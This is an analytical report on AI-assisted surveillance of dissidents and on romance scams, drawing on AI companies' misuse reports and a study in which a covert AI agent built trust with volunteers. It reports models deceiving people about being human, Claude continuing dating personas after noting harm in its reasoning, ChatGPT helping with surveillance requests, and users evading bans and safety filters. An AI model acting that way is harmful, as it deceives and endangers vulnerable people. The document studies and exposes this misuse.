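The Zignal purchase covers software, not a team. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* quotes a pamphlet in which Zignal claims that its product analyses more than eight billion posts a day and turns them into "curated detection feeds". Schwenk (2025), in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*, notes that the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use it. A licence gives ICE staff access to the feeds, but it does not show what they search for or whether they score anyone's sentiment.

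An older contractor, Giant Oak, helped ICE with immigration decisions. During Trump's first term and under Joe Biden, its work included searching for "derogatory" posts about the United States, according to The Intercept. Such a search looks for opinions, so even a polite post that threatened nobody might count against the person who wrote it.

### Why a negative score is not evidence of a threat

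Suppose two people post about ICE. One writes, "ICE took my neighbour on her way to church. I'm sick with rage, and I hate what this agency has become." The other writes, "Lovely evening! Finally found out which house is Officer Reed's. Can't wait to surprise him tonight."

A sentiment program would rate the first post as strongly negative, because of "sick", "rage" and "hate", and the second as positive. Both ratings would be correct. But the first writer is grieving and threatens no one, while the second names a target, a place and a time. The second writer may also be a friend bringing a birthday cake, and nobody can tell from the score or the post. Sentiment measures whether a writer likes something, whereas a threat is a statement of intent to harm, which people can make in any tone.

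Angry criticism of ICE is far more common than threats against it. If 600,000 negative posts appeared in a day and 60 of them were threats, someone reading them all would go through an average of 10,000 posts for each threat, and would still miss threats written in a cheerful tone. Software trained to find mentions of a target, a weapon or a plan would be much more useful, and ICE asked for that too.

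ICE could still defend the count of negative references as a measure of the general mood. Hostility may rise before people attack a building, and a sudden increase might be a reason to post more guards. That use would require only totals by date and place, so it would give ICE no reason to collect the names of the people who wrote the posts.

### Threats against staff and protected speech

The agencies' basic argument is serious. ICE says much of the threatening activity against it starts online and has spread to physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. Threatening to kill an officer is a crime, and any employer would want to know early about such threats to its staff.

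DHS says that since Trump returned to office, assaults on officers have risen by 1,300%, vehicle attacks by 3,200% and death threats by 8,000%. But an 8,000% increase could mean a rise from 2 death threats to 162 or from 100 to 8,100, which would justify very different programmes. According to YAC News, DHS withheld the annual number of death threats when reporters asked for it. The department also denies conducting mass surveillance and calls any allegation that it is trying to "squash" free speech "categorically FALSE".

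Critics accept that threats exist but object to how much else the programme collects. The Intercept points out that a hostile post about ICE is legal. The First Amendment protects even crude abuse of a government agency, but not "true threats", which are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is quoted in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* as saying that ICE appears to be using threats as "an excuse to go after people" whose remarks it dislikes.

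The two sides could agree on much if ICE collected only threats. They disagree mostly about the negative references and the people who reach an undefined "level of concern". Even if DHS's figures on attacks are all correct, they do not show why the agency needs a daily tally of criticism.

### What ICE is known to have done with people's posts

The clearest early case involved no scoring software. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails from court filings in which ICE officials discussed an immigrant in Southern California whom they wanted to arrest. They noted from his Facebook posts that he was "broken hearted" and confirmed his identity from pictures of his father's birthday party. The officials may have read his mood correctly, but they used his Facebook check-in at a Home Depot to find and arrest him.

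In August 2026, a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished as The Currency's *How ICE Is Weaponizing Social Media Against Its Critics*, found that contractors were producing daily reports and dossiers on ICE's critics, with people's names, birth dates, workplaces and locations. The contractors looked for possible threats to agents and for activities that could disrupt ICE's operations. The monitoring covered US citizens, as well as groups that warn their neighbours when ICE is nearby. Hannah Critchfield, one of the reporters, told PBS that ICE was searching for speech that could endanger "the agency's mission", a much broader category than speech that endangers its staff.

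YAC News reports that agents from the office that ran the monitoring contract tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station. The government has also sent subpoenas to social media companies to find out who runs certain accounts. Reddit objected to one, arguing that its users' speech was protected. More recently the government turned to grand jury subpoenas, and no charges had followed in those cases when the Journal published its report. Lauren Regan, a lawyer for several people investigated over their posts, told the newspaper that the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and "nothing that comes close to true threats". She represents one side, but the absence of charges is consistent with her account.

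Agencies may also be able to read private messages. The rule that limits ICE's contractors to public posts does not bind federal agents, and the New York Times reported in August 2026 that DHS had infiltrated group chats of left-leaning organisations during its immigration crackdown in Minnesota.

These reports show that ICE's contractors search for posts and identify the people who write them, but not how much sentiment scores contribute to that work. An analyst can find angry posts about ICE by searching for its name, so a dossier on a critic does not prove that software rated the critic's mood. CBP's records show that it paid for ONYX and that the product can chart emotions, but not that an officer ever acted on a chart.

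### Non-citizens, lawsuits and oversight

Non-citizens have more to lose than citizens when the government reads their posts, even if it reads them correctly. The government can cancel a visa without charging its holder with a crime, whereas citizens usually face punishment for speech only if a prosecutor brings a case. 404 Media reports that by April 2025 the government had revoked hundreds of students' visas, many over protests against Israel. That month DHS announced that another of its agencies, which handles immigration applications, would screen applicants' social media for antisemitism. The Brennan Center's *The Government’s Growing Trove of Social Media Data* (2025) describes a proposal to make more people hand over their account names, which would also expose the US citizens they talk to.

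In *UAW v. Department of State*, filed in New York in October 2025, three unions that represent graduate student workers allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to monitor what every visa holder and other non-citizen in the country says online, with particular attention to people at universities. According to the complaint, as summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the programme grew out of an effort called "Catch and Revoke", and analysts in a "Tiger Team" compiled records on speakers the government disliked. The unions want the court to end the programme and bar officials from relying on its records. The tracking project lists the case as still in litigation.

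EPIC and three individuals filed a separate suit in California in July 2026, alleging that DHS uses facial recognition, body cameras and licence-plate readers to record protesters and people who observe immigration arrests. The plaintiffs say the department then retaliated against some of them by cancelling their access to faster airport screening. A ruling on whether DHS may keep files on lawful critics could also affect ICE's social media dossiers, although the suit is not about sentiment scores.

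Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of DHS, told the Monitor that ICE's monitoring "chills First Amendment-protected speech". People who have read about agents at a critic's door, or about students losing visas, have a reason to write less. Callahan was giving an expert judgment, not a measurement. Researchers could estimate the size of the effect by asking non-citizens what they have stopped posting, or by comparing their public activity before and after the programmes became known.

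CBP's internal documents list its Counter Network Division among the units that needed Fivecast's software. Yahoo News reported in 2021 that the division had gathered information on journalists. A supervisor there had told investigators, "We are the ones making the guidelines." The DHS inspector general referred an official who worked with the division for possible prosecution, but prosecutors brought no charges.

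ICE's 2025 request lets the agency audit its contractor, probably monthly, quarterly and yearly. These audits could catch analysts who break the rules, but they would not catch rules that are too broad, because ICE wrote them. ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which usually investigates misconduct by ICE employees, is in charge of the contract. Someone who wanted to report an agent for punishing them over a post might have to complain to the same office that was monitoring their posts.

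## State security contractors who use commercial language models to track dissent

ICE and CBP buy monitoring tools from specialist firms. In China, Iran and elsewhere, people working for police and security services have used ordinary accounts with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most of the public evidence comes from the two companies' reports on accounts they have banned.

### The "Peer Review" pitches and the social media "probe"

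The users described in OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) wrote in Chinese and worked during mainland Chinese office hours. They asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, it would collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram, Reddit and other platforms and look for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

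Another user in the group had ChatGPT debug code for the tool. The code mostly referred to a version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download, as the model that would analyse the posts. OpenAI saw the pitches and some of the code, but it never saw the tool run on its models and does not know whether anyone ran it elsewhere. Meta did not confirm that its model was involved. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*, the company said that if it was, the users had many other models to choose from, including Chinese ones.

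The sales pitch is good evidence that somebody was building such a tool, but not that it worked, since people write pitches to impress buyers. The tool's main job was fairly easy, though, because software can find an invitation to a march without working out how the author feels.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms for ethnic, religious and political content and for what the user called extremist speech. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities about journeys by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from western China. The term "high-risk" was not defined. Neither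 user ran the monitoring on ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool.

### Chinese police units and a contractor's briefings

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers stronger evidence because several of the users it describes ran the analysis with Claude itself.

Anthropic believes a municipal cyber police unit in China was among the users of one group of accounts. The unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, to operate a "sentiment monitoring" system. The system collected material through a web browser, queried a government surveillance database and sent supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. One of the social media accounts it followed belongs to Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, who uses X to publish protest footage and censored news from China.

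Anthropic linked two other users to the same work, which the Chinese state calls "stability maintenance". A police academy student used Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". This control included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, and watching their movements and communications. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. It also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten people or whether anyone went to the march.

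Anthropic judged that a separate Chinese operation was probably the work of a contractor with government clients. The operation used Claude to turn between 15 and more than 30 articles a day into "public opinion" briefings for officials. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity, put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations", and replaced "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities". Some briefings recommended enforcement action that only a state could take.

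A political sensitivity score reflects how much trouble a text might cause the authorities, whereas a sentiment score reflects its tone. A calm report that a thousand people had lit candles for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would be neutral in tone but extremely sensitive. A furious post about a late bus would have low sensitivity despite its anger. Writers therefore cannot stay safe just by keeping a moderate tone.

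### Sentiment by nationality and a list of 39 accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to monitor social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for information such as each writer's location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each answer. The finished briefings, in formal Arabic, broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives.

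Average sentiment by nationality is more plausible than a judgment about one writer, unless the model consistently rates one country's dialect as angrier than another's. The confidence ratings don't protect against this because the same model produces them. They would be informative only if the vendor had checked them against people whose views it knew from other sources. Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the vendor had used later stages, such as infiltrating private chat groups, against real targets.

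Anthropic also banned 16 accounts run by two linked units that it is highly confident are associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The unit wanted to assess opposition sentiment, but it also analysed the social network around the tweets, so it may have chosen some of the 39 accounts because of whom they talked to, regardless of the mood of their posts.

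The same unit claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Both units supplied data to a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had an "action" tab.

No outsider can calculate the precision of the list of 39. Researchers can check a depression flag against a clinical interview, but there is no comparable test for being an "opponent", a category the security service defines itself. Anyone the unit listed by mistake would have no obvious way to find out or appeal, and anyone it listed correctly could be in greater danger.

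### Recruitment through debt, separation and disillusionment

Another user in China was looking for people who might inform on Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army. The user knew no Arabic and wanted to reach people with access to the fighters' units. Anthropic's best guess, made with low confidence, is that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

The user had extracted messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, including profiles of people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It scored candidates on how approachable they seemed, drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert, checking the deception for dialect,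 military vocabulary and psychology. The user offered some targets payment for reports on the units.

The user also singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that only someone who can coordinate with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

Without the guesses about money and disillusionment, the user in this case would have had a mass of messages and little idea whom to try to recruit or what to offer. The guesses did not need to be very accurate, because a recruiter, like the people behind the fake dating apps in the same report, can fail with almost everyone and still succeed. Failed attempts mostly harm the targets, since a soldier whose comrades discover such an offer may come under suspicion even after refusing it. Anthropic describes recruitment attempts but does not report that anyone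 accepted.

Opposition groups can use the same methods. Anthropic linked another network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government. Members of the network used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist in live political conversations. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

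Security services may also try to cause distress. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wrote status reports on "cyber special operations" against the government's critics. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, including attacks on dissidents' mental health. In one case, operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian with pictures of a gravestone. The user claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up. A tool that detected despair in a target's posts could show such a team that its harassment was working, but OpenAI's account does not show that this team had one.

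### What language models changed

Older sentiment software could show that anger at a government had risen in a city, but analysts then had to read the posts, translate them, look up the writers and draft a report. A language model can help with all of these tasks, so an officer who asks about the public mood could have a list of the writers' names the same day.

Language models can greatly reduce the labour this work requires. According to Anthropic, one Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. In a related case, one operator ran four lines of work at once, turning sources in several languages into dossiers. Each dossier had to list the target's scandals and "grab handles", a Chinese Communist Party term for leverage.

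One person working full-time could spend about five minutes checking each of 2,000 investigations a month. The office may have several people, and some investigations may be trivial. But the time available to review each one shrinks as output grows, so more of the model's mistakes are likely to end up in people's files.

Sabin (2026), *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who argues that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support him on which groups are targeted, since China was watching Uyghurs, Tibetans and Falun Gong long before it had language models. Lower costs may still change which members of those groups governments watch. The religious affairs operation covered senior Catholic cardinals and also private citizens, whom a smaller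 or slower office might never have investigated.

At least one of these operations still relied on many human staff. According to OpenAI, the user behind the "cyber special operations" reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. The operators used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, but they also did a great deal of work manually.

### What the companies' policies forbid

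Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the latter in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit most of what these users did. The two policies differ more on emotions.

| Activity | Anthropic's rule | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and profiling | Bans tracking people without consent, and building tools to do it | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation |
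| Inferring emotions | Bans systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans it at work and in education, with similar exceptions |
| Government use | May tailor restrictions in contracts with some government customers | Requires approval for national security, intelligence and police use |

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples for software that acts on its own, such as monitoring people's online activity without notifying them or getting their consent.

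Anthropic's emotion rule is broader, but its scope depends on how "safety" is interpreted. A police force could describe almost any monitoring of angry people as a safety measure, although the ban on tracking would still apply. Anthropic also allows aggregated or anonymised analysis that does not serve a prohibited purpose, so a chart of public mood might be acceptable even if a list of angry people drawn from the same posts would not be. OpenAI does not specifically ban emotion inference outside workplaces and schools, but its rules against profiling and inferring sensitive attributes would cover many such cases.

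These policies do constrain customers who obey them. In 2025, Anthropic's rules barred customers from tracking a person's "emotional state" without consent, and US law enforcement agencies felt the rules restricted their work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

OpenAI has a separate set of principles for government partners that rule out "mass domestic surveillance". The term includes inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them, as well as retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. But it covers only a government's surveillance of its own population and others within its jurisdiction, so it would not cover a government that watched a critic living abroad. OpenAI's general rules on profiling would still protect the critic, unless the company had granted that government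 an exception.

### Refusals, bans and shared indicators

Both companies train their models to refuse requests that break these rules, but the models refused inconsistently. Some responses gave only partial help. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a user who asked for a system to automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", a term Chinese police use for people on their watchlists. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it.

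In an outside test, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) gave the free version of ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance and judged that it gave substantive help with 33. One was for a product that would secretly profile employees, and ChatGPT explained how to estimate who was likely to resign or make a formal complaint. The rate does not apply to surveillance requests in general, because Hussain chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, ran each in a fresh session, and included some that could pass for ordinary technical work, such as planning a network of street cameras.

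A firm refusal may not stop an operation. In October 2025, the user in the "cyber special operations" case asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, according to OpenAI.

Account bans are more likely to work if the company acts early, as Anthropic did with the Gulf platform. They are less effective against someone who can open another account. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how users there reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a person's location.

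Companies can make it harder for a banned user to move elsewhere by sharing indicators such as web domains, account names and patterns of behaviour. A tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya. That case did not involve surveillance, but similar sharing could help catch a contractor who uses both companies' models.

### Models that run locally

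A company can ban users from a model that runs on its own servers, but not from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company can't see what those users type or switch the model off remotely.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and a language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The officer does not have to show a court order, although Malian law requires one for some of these records. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's role in the design but did not stop the finished platform, because it ran local models on the customer's own machines.

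Klein told Sabin that Anthropic had seen other users move to open-source models after its safeguards caused them too much trouble. Some users may have relied on open-source models from the start. The "Peer Review" code relied mostly on Llama, and the user who wrote the "cyber special operations" reports claimed that provincial teams had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm that claim.

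Sorting posts does not require the most powerful models. None of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and researchers have screened Reddit posts for depression risk on ordinary hardware. Local models are probably good enough for much of this work.

Anyone running a local model still has to obtain people's messages. Social media companies can make it harder to collect posts in bulk, and phone companies can insist on a court order where the law requires one. These safeguards would work whichever model a security service used, but they offer little protection where the state can compel phone companies to cooperate or tap their networks itself.

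### How much the companies' reports can prove

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot see the accounts or read the conversations. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. OpenAI called its October 2025 cases a "limited snapshot" that suggested use by individuals rather than whole institutions. Anthropic's later report describes daily routines and a staff manual inside a state security bureau. Use by security services may have grown between the two reports, or the companies may have caught different people.

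Some details have outside support. Voice of America had reported the false rumours of Jie Lijian's death in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account that had posted an obituary at the time. The platform that Anthropic linked to S2T closely matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described three years earlier. Many other claims come only from the users, who were writing to impress a client or a superior.

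The companies also have an interest in how readers see these cases. OpenAI introduces its October 2025 findings with an argument for "democratic AI", which it contrasts with China's "autocratic version". This position gives the company a reason to highlight Chinese users, though it does not make the findings false.

The reports would also not include surveillance that the companies permit, because a company has no misuse to report when a government agency monitors people under a contract that allows it. The absence of US agencies from these cases therefore does not show that they do not use language models this way.

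## Romance scammers and the experiment that tested automated trust-building

The user who sought informants in Syria looked for people short of money or separated from their families. Romance scammers look for similar weaknesses to steal from people. In romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, a scammer builds affection or trust over weeks of messages and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Criminal gangs run many of these scams from compounds in South-East Asia, where trafficked workers do much of the typing under threat of violence.

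### Hook, Line and Sinker

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues divide the scam into three stages. During the Hook, workers message strangers in bulk, often by pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. During the Line, which lasts weeks or months, they write to the remaining targets every day, offer sympathy and mention their success as investors. In the Sinker, a senior scammer takes over and persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Victims see invented profits and can often withdraw a small sum at first. When they try to withdraw more, the scammers demand fees or blame a system error, and eventually disappear.

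Scammers judge a victim's state of mind when they choose whom to pursue, adjust their tone and decide when to ask for money. They look for targets who seem lonely, eager for contact and unsceptical, and they also ask direct questions. One trafficking survivor said workers had to learn a target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue.

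Tone depends more on what the target has just written, and workers now often paste the chat into ChatGPT to get a suitable reply. The timing of the request depends on whether the target seems to trust the persona. One worker described passing an account to another team once the relationship felt "kind of stable". A senior scammer must then notice hesitation and respond to it at once, which probably takes more skill at reading moods than anything earlier in the scam. Insiders said gangs keep this work for their best people.

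Like the recruiter in Syria, a gang can tolerate many wrong guesses, since each takes up only some of a worker's time. If software did the chatting, each wrong guess would take up even less, and gangs would have less reason to stop messaging anyone.

### Interviews with 145 insiders

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers, smugglers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and took notes instead of recording the interviews, for safety. People who escape and agree to talk may not be typical, but they know how the work is organised.

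The researchers estimate that 87% of scam labour is routine conversation that a language model could take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line and the other 13% handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technology. It does not measure hours worked, and other compounds may divide the work differently.

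From late 2024 the interviewers asked more about AI, and all 34 insiders they spoke to in this period said ChatGPT was part of daily work, mainly for translating, polishing tone and drafting replies. One preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. The gangs' clearest use of AI was therefore to express emotion rather than detect it.

No one described a language model running the whole Line stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour still cost less than the models. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as model prices fall and police put more pressure on the compounds.

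### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues tested whether software could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers through a university and its networks. After a small pilot, 32 people started the main study. The 22 who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants did not know that one partner was an AI agent.

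The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise earlier chats. It waited before replying, made small typos and restarted conversations that had lapsed. The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training. The agent and the human partners all followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

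On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). Participants also rated both partners using questions from three standard scales of trust and connection. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000 if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher for reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of online trust (p = 0.085), but those differences could more easily be due to chance.

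Some participants had doubts during the week. One asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to answer, believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects, and later wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this mostly to hindsight, since the same people had explained the clues away at the time.

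An ethics board approved the deception because telling participants beforehand would have defeated the purpose. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress and banned links, pictures and calls. Software scanned the chats for worrying keywords, staff read them twice a day, and the team had rules for stopping a conversation and referring someone for help. Afterwards the researchers explained the deception and offered to delete participants' data. They recorded no harm, and said the ten people who withdrew did so for lack of time or interest. They have not released the agent's code or full instructions, which scammers could reuse.

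### How far the result extends to real scams

The experiment is good evidence that a language model can pass as a person for a week and win people's trust, but weaker evidence that it would outperform real scammers. The human partners were doing this as part of their normal jobs, and had neither months of practice nor the fear of punishment that drives trafficked workers. Gressel and colleagues accept that a real gang might do better than their human partners.

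The sample is also too small to settle whether the difference in compliance was due to chance. The paper calls the difference significant but names no test. Each participant received both requests, so significance depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard test for paired answers (McNemar's exact test) gives a p-value of 0.03. If none of them did, it gives 0.18, which researchers would not normally call significant. The AI also recommended a different kind of app, a productivity app rather than the human's puzzle app, and some participants may have had more use for it.

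Participants also typically sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, and talking more may itself have built trust. That would help a scammer, but the advantage would come from the AI's ability to keep a conversation going rather than from insight into the victim.

No money was at stake, and agreeing to install a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The chats lasted a week, not months, and contained no romance. The researchers had asked people to keep talking, so the study could not test the Hook, the stage when most targets stop replying.

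Other limits may have led the experiment to understate how well an automated agent can build trust with scam victims. The participants were probably more used to digital technology than many victims are. Newer models also outperform both of the models that ran the agent, so a current model might do even better.

### Reading moods or just writing well

The experiment did not isolate the effect of mood inference. Claude may have picked up on participants' moods as it wrote, but the researchers did not compare it with an equally fluent and attentive partner that ignored those moods. The closest the agent came to detecting mood was checking whether someone who had gone quiet seemed open to more conversation.

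Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, came closer. They asked 30 friends and relatives to use one of two chatbots for help with an imaginary computer problem. One bot scored the sentiment of each message with a simple rule-based program and adjusted its tone to match. Its users rated their trust in it at 4.14 out of 5, against 3.13 for the other bot, though the two bots solved the same share of problems. But the researchers had told the other bot to stay stoic, so a bot that was friendly to everyone, without detecting moods, might have scored just as well as the first.

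*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that good writing can create closeness without responding to the reader's mood. In two studies, 492 people did a text version of an exercise designed to make strangers feel close quickly. People or a language model had written the partner's replies in advance, so the replies could not respond to a participant's mood. In emotional conversations, the AI's replies created more closeness than replies from real people when the researchers labelled the AI's replies as human.

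In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, neither a chatbot's warmth nor its use of context significantly affected trust. People with more emotional trust in the chatbot were less persuaded by it, while those who thought it competent were more persuaded. If the same holds for scams, a victim's affection may matter less than the belief that the scammer understands investments.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which concerns language models that persuade people while secretly adapting to their physiology, may come closest to isolating the effect of sensing someone's state. But a scammer on WhatsApp has only the text. A clean test for text would use two agents that write equally warmly and often. One would receive an assessment of the participant's actual mood, and the other an assessment of somebody else's. If the two did equally well, restricting emotion-detection software would do little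 to prevent these scams.

### Romance scams on Claude and ChatGPT

Scammers seem to value emotional skill in a model. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers that offered several AI models and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" (one with high emotional intelligence). The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and could help them write to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. The advertisement indicates what the seller thought scammers wanted, but it doesn't measure how well Claude judged anyone's mood. Anthropic did not estimate how many users had defrauded someone.

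A much larger operation used the software to hold the conversations. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. They handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

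This case shows that automated courtship can already operate on a large scale, although it was not romance-baiting, since the studio made its money by charging users to send messages and find matches. The personas moved through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, which suggests that timing depended little on each user's mood. However, the studio's software did track one mental state by recording which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

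Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. In a few cases the model identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the payments or the deception.

OpenAI reported a more conventional scam in February 2026. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia invented a dating agency for Indonesian men and aimed its advertisements at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, which suggest wealth more than loneliness. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to Telegram, where human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks.

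The scammers also had ChatGPT compile daily reports that estimated the final sum they could extract from each target. OpenAI believes the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. That estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second Cambodian network, which the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network's members switched between romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Some kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts. These details fit what the trafficking survivors told Gressel and colleagues.

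### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $929 million from confidence and romance scams and $8.6 billion from investment scams in 2025. Romance-baiting combines the two, so neither figure measures it. Both figures also leave out losses that victims were too embarrassed to report.

Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893.3 million of losses across all types of crime, according to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site. Romance scams made up just over $19 million of that, which is about 2% of all reported romance scam losses. The true share is probably much higher, because victims can only mention AI if they notice it, and they have little chance of noticing that ChatGPT translated or polished a message.

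### Safety filters and questions about identity

Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that developers can use to screen messages for harmful content. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 romance-baiting conversations, because sending real ones to outside companies would have been unethical. Each conversation covered seven days of the Hook and Line stages, and three experts checked 40% of them for realism. The researchers also generated other scams and ordinary chats for comparison. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

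| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper nevertheless reports a detection rate of 0% for romance-baiting, because the researchers judged every flag to be a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's filter classed an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. With at least 200 messages in each conversation, even a filter that rarely errs will sometimes flag a message by mistake.

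The result is less surprising given that OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abuse, not fraud, and that the conversations ended before anyone asked for money. Llama Guard did well on scams that contain open threats or demands. The test therefore shows that checking messages one at a time will miss a scam made up of kind messages, but it leaves open whether a detector built to find such scams would also fail.

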